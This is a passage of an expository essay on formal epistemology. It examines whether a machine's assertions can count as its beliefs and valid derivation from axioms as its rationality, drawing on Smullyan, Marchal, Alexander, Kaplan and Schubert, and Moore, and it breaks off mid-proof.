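# Can a Machine Believe What It Asserts? Formal Definitions of Rational Belief and Human Rationality

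## The two definitions and the terms they use

Formal epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief with mathematical models. The believer in such a model, called an agent, is much simpler than a person. It has no body or senses, and often it only produces sentences. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) compares its agent to an intelligent system abandoned in an empty room, listing theorems to pass the time. Logicians use these agents to find out what a reasoner can consistently believe, especially about itself, and some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use them as idealised reasoning machines.

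To prove theorems about a machine's beliefs, we must first define which sentences it believes. Under the *assertion definition*, a machine believes a sentence if and only if it asserts that sentence, meaning that it prints, outputs or proves it. The *derivation definition* adds that a machine is rational if and only if everything it asserts is an axiom or follows from its axioms by valid rules. Logicians write Bp for "the agent believes p", so under the assertion definition Bp means "the machine asserts p". The mathematician Bruno Marchal taught this usage on an internet mailing list, where he agreed with Hal Finney that a machine "believes" whatever it writes down as a theorem (Marchal 2004).

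The two definitions are independent. A machine that prints sentences at random has many beliefs under the assertion definition but is almost certainly irrational under the derivation definition. A philosopher can also accept either definition and reject the other. Someone who thinks that a theorem prover reasons impeccably but believes nothing accepts only the derivation definition. To accept only the assertion definition, someone might grant that a weather station believes "it will rain" because it prints those words, but judge its rationality by how often rain follows. Because the derivation definition doesn't mention belief, both definitions are needed to define a rational believer, a machine whose every belief is an axiom or a consequence of its axioms.

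### Formal systems and the swan machine

*Formal systems*, a page of notes from Trinity College Dublin, defines a formal system as a language (which fixes what counts as a sentence), a set of axioms, and a set of rules for deriving further sentences. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or comes from earlier sentences by a rule. A theorem is a sentence that has a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds that a mechanical procedure must be able to tell whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules. A machine can therefore derive sentences and check proofs without understanding them. The system does not include an interpretation, so "swan" is only a mark until somebody says what it stands for.

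A very small example is enough for most of what follows. Call it the swan machine. Its language has one name, "Cygnus", two descriptions, "is a swan" and "is white", and the usual logical words. It has two axioms, "every swan is white" and "Cygnus is a swan", and its rules are those of classical logic, the standard logic of textbooks. It reasons like this:

1. Every swan is white. (Axiom.)
2. If Cygnus is a swan, then Cygnus is white. (From 1, since what holds of everything holds of Cygnus.)
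3. Cygnus is a swan. (Axiom.)
4. Cygnus is white. (From 2 and 3, by modus ponens, the rule that leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q".)

When the machine prints line 4, it believes that Cygnus is white under the assertion definition. It is also rational under the derivation definition, as long as everything it prints has a derivation of this kind. The first axiom is false, because black swans live in Australia. Line 4 can still be true if Cygnus is a white swan, but it is false if Cygnus is a black one. This doesn't affect whether the machine is rational, because the derivation definition concerns only how assertions are derived from the axioms.

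It would be odd to say that the machine *knows* that every swan is white. Marchal illustrates the difference between belief and knowledge with a common algebra mistake. People say that they believed (a + b)² = a² + b² and were wrong, not that they knew it and were wrong. Alexander therefore gives his *knowing* agents an extra axiom, which the swan machine could not satisfy, that whatever such an agent knows is true.

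A system is consistent if no contradiction follows from it, and sound if all its theorems are true. The swan machine is consistent but unsound. It is unsound because one of its axioms is false, and an axiom counts as a theorem with a one-line proof. It is consistent because both axioms are true in a world whose only swan is white and named Cygnus. Valid rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, so everything the machine can derive is true in that world. A sentence and its negation cannot both be true in the same world, so the machine cannot derive both. Soundness implies consistency, but the swan machine shows that consistency does not imply soundness. Marchal (2018) gives another example, a robot that describes the Venus de Milo while standing in front of a different sculpture.

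(Textbooks also apply "sound" to a logic, and there it has a weaker meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* uses it for the fact that no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The swan machine's *logic* is sound in that sense. Its list of beliefs is not.)

The last term is deductive closure, the property of believing everything that follows from what one believes. In *Forever Undecided*, a book of logic puzzles, Smullyan (1987) describes a machine that prints every proposition it proves. He calls the machine logically qualified if it eventually proves every tautology (a sentence true solely because of the meaning of words like "and", "or" and "not") and, whenever it proves both p and "if p then q", eventually proves q. Such a machine eventually proves everything that follows in propositional logic from what it has proved. Smullyan then imagines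 reasoners with the same powers.

The derivation definition limits what a rational machine may assert but sets no minimum, so a machine that prints "Cygnus is a swan" over and over, or never prints anything, satisfies it. Adding deductive closure as a minimum requires logical omniscience, which means the agent believes all logical truths and all consequences of its beliefs, however long the proofs. The "possible worlds" model, a standard way of modelling belief, has this requirement built in. In this model an agent believes whatever is true in every world it has not ruled out, and as Kaplan and Schubert (2000) point out, it therefore believes whatever its beliefs entail.

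Whether a machine believes a sentence can depend on whether "asserts" means "has printed" or "can prove". A swan machine switched on a second ago may not have reached line 4 yet, in which case it believes that Cygnus is white only on the second reading. Smullyan reads Bp as "believes (or will believe)", which makes the order of printing irrelevant. The two readings pick out the same sentences for a machine that eventually prints all its theorems, but not for one that stops early or prints only when asked a question.

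### Valid inferences and valid sentences

In the derivation definition, "valid" applies to rules. An inference is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are true, or, in the stricter wording of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, if logic alone makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A rule is valid if every inference it permits is valid. Suppose a rival machine starts from the axioms "every swan is white" and "Bianca is white" and prints "Bianca is a swan". Its rule is invalid because it would also let the machine conclude that a white cat is a swan. The derivation definition therefore counts the machine as irrational even if Bianca is a swan.

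Logicians also call some *sentences* valid, in a different sense. Davis's textbook chapter *Logic* calls a sentence valid if it is true under every interpretation, purely by virtue of the logic. "Cygnus is white" doesn't qualify, because it is false if "Cygnus" names a crow. The longer sentence "if every swan is white and Cygnus is a swan, then Cygnus is white" is valid. It stays true whatever "swan", "white" and "Cygnus" stand for, so it carries no information about birds.

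The phrase "a machine that proves valid theorems" is ambiguous. It can mean that the machine reaches its theorems by valid inference, or that the theorems themselves are valid sentences. The swan machine fits the first meaning but not the second, because its first axiom is not a valid sentence. Any other machine that asserts something beyond the truths of logic also fails to fit the second meaning.

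Marchal's correspondent Brent Meeker made this mistake in their 2018 exchange about soundness, when he wrote that the theorems of a sound theory are tautologies, "i.e. they are valid inferences from the axioms". Marchal replied that number theorists might be nervous to hear Fermat's theorem called a tautology. Fermat's last theorem follows validly from the axioms of mathematics, but it is not a tautology, because it is not true under every reading of the symbols for numbers and addition.

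Davis draws the same distinction among axioms. Logical axioms hold for every theory in the logic, while *proper* axioms are the starting points of one particular theory. Both of the swan machine's axioms are proper. If the derivation definition allowed only valid sentences, a rational machine could have no proper axioms beyond logical truths, and so no beliefs about swans, the weather or its owner. Marchal told Finney in 2004 that he had never restricted the machine to tautologies, and that it could have a "personal life" and pick up non-logical beliefs. Excluding such beliefs is plainly not the intention, so the sensible reading of the definition is the one about inference.

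### What one contradiction does

Adding a third axiom, "Cygnus is not white", makes the swan machine inconsistent, because it could already derive "Cygnus is white". The inconsistency affects more than what the machine can derive about Cygnus. Let q be any sentence in the language, for instance "nothing is a swan".

1. Cygnus is white. (Derived above.)
2. Cygnus is white, or q. (From 1, since an "or" sentence is true if either half is.)
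3. Cygnus is not white. (The new axiom.)
4. q. (From 2 and 3, since one half of the "or" sentence is out and the other must hold.)

Nothing in these lines depends on what q is, so the machine can derive every sentence and its negation. Smullyan reaches the same result slightly differently. The sentence "if p and not-p, then q" is a tautology, because an "if" sentence in classical logic is false only when its first half is true and its second half false, and "p and not-p" is never true. From this tautology and "p and not-p", a machine can derive q by modus ponens. A deductively closed set of beliefs therefore contains a contradiction exactly when it contains every sentence. It follows that a classical system is consistent exactly when there is at least one sentence it cannot derive. Some logicians reject the rule behind line 4 to avoid this result, but the swan machine's rules are classical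 and include it.

The derivation definition, as it stands, counts the contradictory machine as rational. Each sentence it prints follows from its axioms by valid rules, so it can print anything and still be rational. Anyone who finds that absurd has to add consistency as a separate requirement. The assertion definition also has an odd result, because a machine need not assert everything it can derive. The contradictory machine might print only "Cygnus is white", forever. It would then have a single, unobjectionable belief, even though every sentence follows from its axioms.

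### Stipulation and analysis

Hardly anyone applies the assertion definition of belief to people. An actor who says on stage that his father's ghost has spoken to him does not believe it. Whether such cases count against the definition depends on whether it is stipulative or descriptive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes stipulative definitions, which give a word a meaning without claiming that earlier speakers used it that way, from descriptive ones, which have to fit existing usage. Philosophers who try to say what knowledge or freedom is are giving descriptive definitions, so a mismatch with usage is an objection to them, though it would not be an objection to a stipulative definition. The encyclopedia's example of a stipulation is the invented word "raimex", defined as a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, which makes it immediately certain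 that "raimexes are rational".

"The swan machine believes what it prints" is certain in the same trivial way. Replacing "believes" with a made-up verb would leave every proof on the subject valid.

Idealising the agent makes proofs possible. Alexander defends idealisations such as an agent that knows all of the infinitely many axioms of arithmetic, arguing that without them the noise of real-world knowledge would hide its structure. A correspondent told Marchal that he found B clearer as "provable", since one can believe something without having a proof of it. Marchal answered that he used "believe" because Smullyan did, that it suited a psychological view of Gödel's result, and that "any choice of word has some defect". This answer is fair if the definition is a stipulation, but it would not support a claim to have discovered what belief is.

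Meeker raised a harder objection in 2018. He argued that action is the real test of belief, and that Marchal's machines have no concept of acting on their beliefs. Marchal did not see why this should matter, because he wanted to use the machines to derive physics from arithmetic, not to have them move around in their surroundings. Each man is right about a different project, since the objection needs an answer if the assertion definition is meant to analyse what belief is, but not if it only stipulates what the word means.

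A definition can also be what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication, which keeps some central uses of a word and stipulates the rest for a purpose. The "if" of classical logic is an example. It makes "if Cygnus is a teapot, then Cygnus is white" true of any bird, unlike the English "if", but logicians keep it because it serves their purposes. The most charitable reading of both definitions is probably that they are explications. The swan machine's "beliefs" can be false, lead to further beliefs, and clash, much as a person's can. But the machine cannot assert anything it does not believe, and the philosopher Bernard Williams thought this inability important enough to give the state of such a machine its own name, "B-state".

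The definitions' omissions matter most when someone applies a theorem about machines to people. Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit what certain formal systems can prove about themselves. By stipulation, they also limit what a machine can believe about itself. They limit what people can believe about themselves only if human belief is enough like assertion, and human reasoning enough like derivation, for the proofs to apply.

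No stipulation can settle whether belief is more than assertion, a state that lies behind what a speaker says and also shows in what the speaker does. Nor can it settle whether rationality is more than derivation. If the swan machine had a camera and were shown a black swan, none of its rules would let it give up its first axiom. A person who saw the same bird and still insisted that every swan is white would be reasoning validly from a premise, but few people would call that rational.

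## The case for counting a machine's assertions as its beliefs

People can define belief however they like, so the assertion definition has to be justified by its usefulness. Its main attraction is that an observer can apply it without opening the machine or having a theory of what beliefs are or which things have minds. To find out what the swan machine believes, we read its printout. Even J. R. Lucas, the philosopher who used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines, wrote of machines producing formulas as true.

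Alexander, in *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence*, describes what can go wrong with a definition that looks inside. Suppose scientists examine one intelligent machine, find that its knowledge sits in "Memory Bank 35", and define machine knowledge as the contents of that bank. The next machine may have no Memory Bank 35. Alexander's alternative is to imagine ordering the machine, in plain English, to enumerate the sentences it knows, and to count it as knowing whatever it would eventually list. The order works equally well on machines with quite different insides, as long as they understand English and obey. (Alexander is defining knowledge. For belief, one drops any requirement that the listed sentences be true.)

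A definition like this turns disputed principles into claims about behaviour. "Whatever the agent knows is true" becomes "every sentence the machine would list is true". "If the agent knows p, and knows that if p then q, it knows q" becomes "if the machine would list p and 'if p then q', it would also list q". Alexander uses these principles to sort machines into those that satisfy them and those that don't, and two philosophers who disagree about what knowledge is can still agree on which machines belong in which group.

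The definition also lets us read results about formal systems as results about believers, and Smullyan's *Forever Undecided* depends on this. Gödel used the letter B for *beweisbar*, German for "provable", and Smullyan calls it a fortunate coincidence that B also suits "believes". Smullyan proves his theorems about reasoners first, then restates them for mathematical systems, changing only the meaning of B from "believes" to "provable".

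Smullyan calls a reasoner *normal* if, whenever he believes p, he also believes Bp (he believes that he believes p). He calls a reasoner *peculiar* if there is some p that he believes while also believing that he doesn't believe it. A peculiar reasoner need not be inconsistent, because being wrong about your own beliefs is different from contradicting yourself. But suppose he is also normal and his beliefs are deductively closed. He believes p, so he believes Bp. He also believes not-Bp, so his beliefs are inconsistent. If we replace "believes" with "proves", the same steps show that a normal system is inconsistent if it proves both p and "p is not provable". The argument doesn't depend on whether the reasoner has a mind. Alexander uses the same correspondence between belief and proof to transfer deeper results, including a limit on what a machine can know about its own code and truthfulness.

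### Marchal and Finney on the letter B

The proof about peculiar reasoners requires a believer with beliefs about its own beliefs. A machine can have such beliefs only if some expression in its language means "I believe". In July 2004 Hal Finney asked Bruno Marchal what could give a letter that meaning.

Finney imagined a machine's printout that included the sentences "q", "Bp" and "if p then q". He was content to call all three beliefs of the machine. Using B as his shorthand for "the machine believes", he could therefore truthfully write Bq, BBp and B(if p then q). But the first B in BBp is our shorthand and the second is a mark that the machine printed, and Finney saw no reason to assume that they mean the same thing. "To the machine, B is just a letter", he wrote, until somebody states the rules that the machine applies to it. He would say that the machine believes Bp, but he hesitated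 to say that it believes that it believes p.

Marchal replied that he deliberately takes a "naive stance" towards the machine, reading Bp as we would use it, to mean that the machine believes p. He pointed out that we already do this without hesitation when the machine prints "if p then q", which we take to mean that p is false or q is true. He also compared the machine to a platonist (someone who thinks that mathematical objects exist independently of us). If you refuse to take a platonist's words at face value, as though something might be wrong with his brain, you will no longer be talking about the same thing, and it will be harder to show him a mistake. Taking the machine at its word likewise allows it to be mistaken. If it prints Bp but never prints p, it has a false belief about itself. Marchal was willing to revise this reading if the evidence called for it, for example if the machine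 turned out to have been talking about what another machine believes.

The comparison with "if" seems to me to help Finney more than Marchal.

We read the swan machine's "if" as "if" because it obeys rules such as modus ponens. A machine that inferred p from "if p then q" and q would give us reason to doubt that its "if" meant the same as ours.

Suppose we add the letter B to the swan machine's language and change nothing else. Let p be "Cygnus is white".

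1. The machine prints p. By the assertion definition, Bp is now true.
2. No rule leads from p to the sentence "Bp", so the machine never prints that sentence. BBp is therefore false.
3. The machine can still print "Bp or not Bp", because that is a tautology whatever B stands for.

We could read this B as "somebody has heard a rumour that", and nothing on the printout would count against us.

Finney suggested constraining the letter B with an axiom, "if p, then Bp", for every sentence p. A machine with this axiom is normal, since it can go from p to Bp by modus ponens. But Finney suspected that the axiom was too powerful, and Marchal agreed that it would also make the machine complete, which is "quite demanding". The problem shows up in the swan machine, whose axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence q, "everything is a swan".

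1. If q, then Bq. (Finney's axiom.)
2. If not-q, then B(not-q). (Finney's axiom again.)
3. q or not-q. (A tautology.)
4. Bq or B(not-q). (From 1, 2 and 3.)

On the naive stance, line 4 means that the machine asserts q or asserts not-q. It asserts neither, so it has a false belief about its own printout. If we read B as "it is true that", all four lines are correct. Finney's axiom therefore fits B better when B means truth than when it means assertion.

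A better candidate is a rule that once the machine has printed p, it may print Bp. Logicians call this the rule of necessitation, as Marchal explained to another correspondent. The rule isn't strictly valid, because p can be true without the machine ever printing it. It is harmless here because the machine applies it only to sentences it has already printed, and printing p makes Bp true.

*Forever Undecided* gives a more explicit mechanism, in which the reasoner keeps something like a diary. If he believes p on day 5, he later believes "I believed p on day 5", and if he doesn't, he later believes that he didn't. He also believes that if he believes p on day 5, then he believes p on some day, which is what Bp means. From this and "I believed p on day 5", he derives Bp. This answers Finney's question about how a machine could get from p to Bp, because each step follows a stated rule and the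 rules refer to what the machine has done.

The reverse direction is harder to guarantee. Smullyan calls a reasoner *stable* if he believes p whenever he believes Bp. Suppose a machine with a diary prints Bp but never prints p. Its diary will record every day that it did not print p, but no finite part of this record contradicts Bp, because the machine might still print p later. Smullyan compares this to holding a cheque marked "payable at some bank" in a world with infinitely many banks, where no finite number of refusals can prove that the cheque is bad.

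Even if a machine is both normal and stable, its B could mean something other than "this machine asserts". A letter meaning "it is true that" would also appear in front of exactly the sentences the machine prints. To justify reading B as "this machine asserts", we would want everything the machine prints about B to be true on that reading, and we would want it to print enough about B to rule out other readings. Marchal was interested in machines of roughly this kind, which he called self-referentially correct.

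He also had a way of building them, starting with a machine that believes the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can assign a number to every sentence and every proof, so that "p has a proof" becomes a statement about numbers. If B abbreviates that statement, its meaning comes from the machine's symbols for addition and multiplication rather than from separate rules for B. One can then prove that the machine is normal, meaning that if it prints p, it can also derive Bp, then BBp, and so on without end.

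Finney was right that identifying a machine's assertions with its beliefs needs a justification, and there is one for machines that know arithmetic. Marchal told him that it would come later, and that in the meantime a mathematician can say "let us consider a normal machine" and see what follows, which is ordinary mathematical practice. But this leaves the naive stance as an unjustified assumption for machines like the swan machine, which has no arithmetic to define B with.

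### Alexander's order to list every fact

Alexander (2018), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, admits to "abusing language" when he identifies a machine with the set of sentences it knows. On this approach, a machine that lists nothing is an agent with no knowledge and no errors. A machine that lists every sentence is also an agent, but it is not truthful because its list includes "0 ≠ 0".

To represent a real agent as a set of sentences, we need a way to get those sentences from the agent. Alexander proposed a thought experiment for this in 2019, using several agents and a fixed formal language that can express certain facts about numbers and about what each agent knows. The experimenter orders each agent to do nothing, until further notice, except utter all the facts it can think of and knows to be true that the language can express. Immediately afterwards, the experimenter isolates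 the agents from all outside stimulus, for example by severing their sensory inputs. Real agents learn from what they observe, so this isolation is needed to fix what they know at a particular moment. Running the experiment on another day could give a different list.

The order also deals with Finney's problem. The language has a letter for each agent's knowledge, and the order specifies what each letter means. For example, "Agent 5 knows p" is true if Agent 5 would utter p after receiving this same order and losing its senses. An agent that understands the order therefore has a rule for using the letters.

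The agents may reason in ways that the language can't express. Alexander imagines an agent that believes a theorem because it trusts the mathematics professor who told it the theorem was true. The agent utters the theorem but not this reason, because the language has no words for the professor. Someone who saw only the list might mistake the theorem for one of the agent's axioms.

Alexander acknowledges that the experiment could fail. An agent might utter "1 = 0" out of spite, or out of anger at losing its senses. It might fall silent, or ignore the language and demand its senses back. It might utter "A" and "if A then B" but never utter "B", because it runs short of memory or is too despondent to continue. A well-meaning agent might also trust a badly behaved one and repeat its errors. Alexander says little about badly behaved agents and applies his theory only to well-behaved ones. He warns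 that, without further constraints, it "would be a mistake" to identify real-world agents with their sets of knowledge.

These failures are a problem for the assertion definition if it is meant to explain what belief is. If believing is just asserting, the spiteful agent believes that 1 = 0. Alexander calls its assertion misbehaviour because he assumes that the agent knows better, which is the familiar problem of insincere assertion. The procedure looks more like a way to measure what a cooperative agent knows than a definition of belief.

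In the later paper, Alexander rules out the failures by assumption. His idealised machines obey every order, and would recite prime numbers forever if told to. A machine ordered to list the sentences it knows therefore lists exactly those it knows, in its own sense of "know". Alexander has a good answer to the objection that this definition is circular because the order contains the word "know". Bob could define "blurple" as the colour of the card Alice picks when he shows her a red card and a blue card and tells her to choose the blurple one. Alice's choice can't depend on a definition she has never heard. Similarly, a machine's response to the word "know" depends on its own understanding of the word, whatever definition we adopt.

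So the person who applies the definition needs no theory of knowledge, but the machine needs a working grasp of the word. The swan machine has none, so the order would have no effect on it. But it prints sentences all day without senses or moods, the condition that Alexander's procedure tries to produce in more complicated agents.

### Three readings of "asserts"

"The machine asserts a sentence" can mean that it has printed the sentence, that it will eventually print it, or that it would answer yes if asked about it. Smullyan's diary uses the first reading for each day, and Alexander's order to enumerate uses the second.

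Researchers in artificial intelligence have drawn similar distinctions between kinds of belief. Doyle's *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation* (1989) separates *manifest* beliefs, which are entries in an agent's memory, from *constructive* beliefs, which the agent works out again whenever it needs them. Doyle notes that other researchers call the manifest ones "assertions" or "axioms" and the constructive ones "theorems". The distinction explains how a finite machine can have infinitely many opinions while storing only a few. Hector Levesque drew a different distinction in 1984. In Doyle's summary, an agent's *explicit* beliefs are those it assents to without prolonged thought, and its *implicit* beliefs are whatever follows from them.

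The table matches these kinds of belief to the three readings. It describes a swan machine that has so far printed only its two axioms but will eventually print all its theorems.

| Reading of "asserts" | Closest kind of belief | What the swan machine believes |
|---|---|---|
| Has printed | Manifest (Doyle) | Its two axioms |
| Will eventually print | Implicit (Levesque) | Everything that follows from the axioms |
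| Would answer yes if asked | Explicit (Levesque), constructive (Doyle) | Whatever its question-answering program accepts |

A machine's assertions match its manifest beliefs only approximately. A machine might print a sentence and then delete it from memory, after which the sentence is no longer a manifest belief.

On the first reading, the machine doesn't yet believe that Cygnus is white. Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, would find this too strict. They say that someone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly believes that Fido is a dog, and the inference about Cygnus has the same form. They also reject the second reading, because it makes agents logically omniscient. For them, to believe something is to see that it is true "with no conscious effort", given what one has learned. Most people who can answer "Is Copenhagen north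 of Rome?" will say they knew the answer all along, even if they had never considered the question. But most people have to work out whether 97 is prime, and will say only that they know it now.

Kaplan and Schubert turn this into a version of the third reading. Each agent has a "belief machine" with two operations. TELL gives it a new sentence, which it may accept or refuse, and ASK returns yes or no for a given sentence. The agent believes exactly the sentences that get a yes. ASK can make inferences but must always finish in finite time. The belief machine covers only easy, automatic reasoning. When a person works out that 97 is prime, some other part of the person does the work and then TELLs the belief machine the result.

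This model also allows one agent to predict another's beliefs. If Mary has learned certain facts, I can TELL them to a fresh copy of my own belief machine and ASK it my question. Kaplan and Schubert prove that the prediction is reliable if everyone has the same kind of belief machine and it meets three conditions. First, telling it something it already believes must not change its beliefs. Second, it must be able to reach any of its possible sets of beliefs through a finite series of inputs that never make it give up a belief. Third, the order of inputs must not matter when it can accept them all without giving up a belief.

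On the third reading, the swan machine's beliefs depend on which ASK program we install. If ASK only searches the printout, the third reading gives the machine the same beliefs as the first. If ASK looks for proofs of up to four lines, the machine already believes that Cygnus is white, but it doesn't believe consequences that need longer proofs.

ASK could also be perfect. The machine's two descriptions allow for four kinds of thing: white swans, other swans, other white things, and things that are neither white nor swans. The axioms make Cygnus a white swan and rule out swans of any other colour. They leave open only whether there are white things that aren't swans, and whether there are things that are neither. If the language has no sign for identity, it can distinguish only four possible worlds that fit the axioms. A sentence follows from the axioms exactly when it is true in all four,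 so ASK can check each world in turn. It answers yes to "Cygnus is white" and no to "Everything is a swan", which is true in only one of the four. With this program, the second and third readings agree about every sentence.

No such program exists for arithmetic, and Alexander uses this fact against the third reading. Suppose a machine always answers yes or no when asked whether it knows a sentence, never says yes to a falsehood, and says yes to everything that follows from Peano arithmetic. We could then ask whether it knows that a given program eventually stops. If the program does stop, arithmetic proves it, because the proof can follow the run step by step, and the machine says yes. If the program never stops, the sentence is false, and the machine says no. The machine could therefore tell which programs eventually stop. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no machine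 can solve.

So there must be theorems of arithmetic to which the machine says no. Among these, one with the shortest proof is either an axiom or follows by modus ponens from two sentences with shorter proofs, to both of which the machine says yes. The machine therefore either fails to know an axiom of arithmetic or fails to draw a one-step conclusion. Alexander concludes that the third reading is a poor definition of *idealised* knowledge. Kaplan and Schubert, who model ordinary believers, would expect such gaps. People miss consequences of what they believe, and a definition that allows for this suits people better.

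Doyle goes further, arguing that an agent's constructive beliefs can include more than the logical consequences of its manifest ones, because agents use defaults, rules of thumb that hold unless something overrides them. They can also include less, because the agent has limited time or its memory contains a contradiction. Take the swan machine with the extra axiom "Cygnus is not white". By logic alone, it would believe everything. Doyle would have it choose a consistent part of its memory to act on, which it can do by dropping one of three axioms. If it drops the new axiom, it believes that Cygnus is white. If it drops "Cygnus is a swan", it can conclude that Cygnus isn't one. If it drops "every swan is white", it can conclude that some swan is not white. The printout is the same in all three cases, so on Doyle's view we could not learn from it which beliefs the machine will act on.

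The assertion definition lets us check a machine's beliefs and apply theorems about formal systems to them, but these advantages belong to different readings of the definition. An observer can find out what a machine has printed by looking, and what it would answer by asking. The theorems, however, concern everything a system can derive, which is what the machine will *eventually* print. An observer can confirm a belief in this sense but may never be able to rule one out. We can have both advantages with the swan machine, because asking the four-world program gives the same result as waiting forever. But if a machine believes Peano arithmetic, we have to choose between beliefs that we can always check and beliefs to which Gödel's and Löb's theorems directly apply.

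## The case for counting valid proof from axioms as rationality

A machine that satisfies the derivation definition never adds an error of its own. Valid rules don't lead from truths to a falsehood, so if the axioms are true, every line the machine derives is true, however long the proof. This guarantee also helps us trace mistakes. If the swan machine prints "Cygnus is white" and we find that Cygnus is black, we know that at least one of its axioms is false. Someone who predicts rain from dark clouds has no such guarantee, because the day can stay dry even when the clouds are dark and the reasoning is sensible.

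We can also check compliance one step at a time. A written proof names the rule and the earlier lines that justify each new line, so someone who knows nothing about swans can check a proof about them, although checking the axiom "every swan is white" requires looking at swans. Step-by-step checking works only if the machine shows its proofs. If it prints only its conclusions, the checker has to find the proofs, and for a machine that believes Peano arithmetic, no procedure can decide for every conclusion whether a proof exists.

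The third attraction is that the standard is the same for every agent. Modus ponens is valid whether a child, a judge or a swan machine uses it. The logician Gottlob Frege, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, held that the laws of logic "prescribe universally how one should think if one is to think at all". John MacFarlane's *Is Logic a Normative Discipline?* shows that much of this authority is not special to logic. We shouldn't judge that a thing differs from itself, because no such judgement could be true. But this argument relies on the norm that we should judge only what is true, and under that norm the laws of any science also prescribe what we should judge. Frege admitted as much for geometry and physics. Given the facts of ornithology, we shouldn't judge that every swan is white, just as, given the laws of logic, we shouldn't judge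 that Cygnus isn't Cygnus. Logic still has a wider scope than ornithology, since its laws apply to every subject.

### Smullyan's ranking of reasoners

The derivation definition does not require a rational machine to assert anything, whereas *Forever Undecided* ranks reasoners by what they can do. Each type in the table has all the abilities of the types above it. The arrow means "if ... then", and each condition holds for all sentences p and q.

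| Type | What it adds, in words | In symbols | An inference that the previous type can't make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It believes every tautology, and if it believes p and "if p then q", it believes q | Bp for every tautology p; if Bp and B(p → q), then Bq | From "Cygnus is a swan" and "if Cygnus is a swan, Cygnus is white" to "Cygnus is white" |
| 2 | It believes that its beliefs are closed under modus ponens | B((Bp and B(p → q)) → Bq) | From "I believe that if Cygnus is a swan, Cygnus is white" to "if I ever believe that Cygnus is a swan, I will believe that Cygnus is white" |
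| 3 | It is normal: if it believes p, it believes that it believes p | If Bp, then BBp | From "Cygnus is white" to "I believe that Cygnus is white" |
| 4 | It believes that it is normal | B(Bp → BBp) | To "if I ever believe that Cygnus is white and also believe that I don't believe it, I will be inconsistent" |

Nothing comes before type 1 in Smullyan's list, but a machine that only copies out its axioms could not make the first inference.

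The beliefs of a type 1 reasoner are closed under modus ponens, but the reasoner may not know this. In its logic, Bp, Bq and B(p → q) are unrelated sentences because no tautology connects them. A type 2 reasoner has a belief that connects them.

A machine that believes it believes nothing shows what normality adds. It prints "not Bp" for every sentence p, along with everything that follows from these denials. It therefore prints every tautology. It also prints every sentence of the form "if Bp and B(p → q), then Bq", because each follows from "not Bp". This machine is of type 2 and consistent, but it is wrong about itself whenever it prints a sentence. If it were normal, it would also have to print Bp whenever it printed p, and so would contradict itself.

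The inference in the last row of the table is the earlier argument about peculiar reasoners, which a type 4 reasoner can apply to itself. The argument needs the step "since I am normal, if I believe p, I will also believe that I believe p". A type 3 reasoner is normal, so the step is true of it, but it may not believe that it is normal, and without that belief it can't take the step.

Types 2 and 4 each add the reasoner's belief in something already true of him. A type 5 reasoner, defined as one who knows that he is of type 4, would add nothing new, because Smullyan proves that every type 4 reasoner already knows this. For example, a type 4 reasoner believes Bp → BBp, and since he is normal, he believes that he believes it. A type 4 reasoner can prove about himself whatever we can prove about all type 4 reasoners by propositional logic.

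This ranking doesn't quite match the derivation definition. Necessitation, the rule that takes a machine from p to Bp, isn't strictly valid, so a strict reader would have to call a type 3 machine irrational for using it. A type 4 machine can do without the rule. Suppose modus ponens is its only rule, and for each of its axioms A we add the axiom BA. Whenever the machine derives q from p and p → q, it can also derive Bp and B(p → q), and then Bq, using its type 2 belief and modus ponens. For each added axiom BA, it can derive BBA using its type 4 belief. The machine is then normal, and every step it takes is valid.

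None of the four types is safe from error. Smullyan calls a reasoner *accurate* if it believes no falsehoods (if Bp, then p). Accuracy is soundness applied to beliefs, so an accurate reasoner is also consistent (there is no p for which Bp and B(not-p)), though a consistent one need not be accurate. An accurate reasoner is stable as well (if BBp, then Bp), because when it believes Bp, Bp is true. (Being stable is harmless, but believing in one's own stability can be ruinous.)

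An inconsistent reasoner can reach type 4, because the ranking measures how much a reasoner can infer. If the swan machine has the extra axiom "Cygnus is not white" and goes on to print every sentence in a language that includes B, it believes all tautologies and all the required sentences about its own beliefs, because it believes every sentence. It is normal and stable for the same reason.

### Moore's ideally rational agent

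The ordinary swan machine will never believe "everything is a swan" or its negation. Smullyan calls such a belief system incomplete, which is no fault here, since the axioms leave the question open. If a type 4 machine believes p, it must also believe that it believes p, but even its four conditions don't require it to recognize when it has no opinion.

Robert Moore, a researcher at SRI International, designed an agent that does notice. Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, asked what an ideally rational agent would believe, given certain premises, if it could also reflect on what it does and doesn't believe. He called the resulting system autoepistemic logic. His example is his own belief that he had no older brother. Nobody had told him so, and he hadn't worked it out from evidence. He believed that he would know if he had an older brother, and he knew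 of none.

Moore contrasts this with guessing that he was an eldest son because most graduates of his university are. That guess can be wrong even if the premise about graduates is true, but the inference about the brother is valid, because if both of its premises are true, Moore has no older brother.

Moore's definition is as follows, with B in place of his letter L. Let A be the agent's premises. A set of beliefs T is a *stable expansion* of A if T contains exactly the sentences that follow, by propositional logic, from these three sources taken together:

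- the premises in A;
- Bp, for every sentence p that is in T;
- not-Bp, for every sentence p that is not in T.

"Stable" has a different meaning here from Smullyan's, but a consistent stable expansion is also stable in his sense. If T contained Bp but not p, it would also contain not-Bp and so be inconsistent.

T appears on both sides of the definition, so we have to propose a T and check whether it satisfies the definition, rather than build it up line by line. Let b be "I have an older brother", and the only premise be "if b, then Bb".

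1. Suppose b is not in T. Then not-Bb is one of the sources. Together with the premise it gives not-b, so not-b is in T. Nothing gives b, so the supposition holds up.
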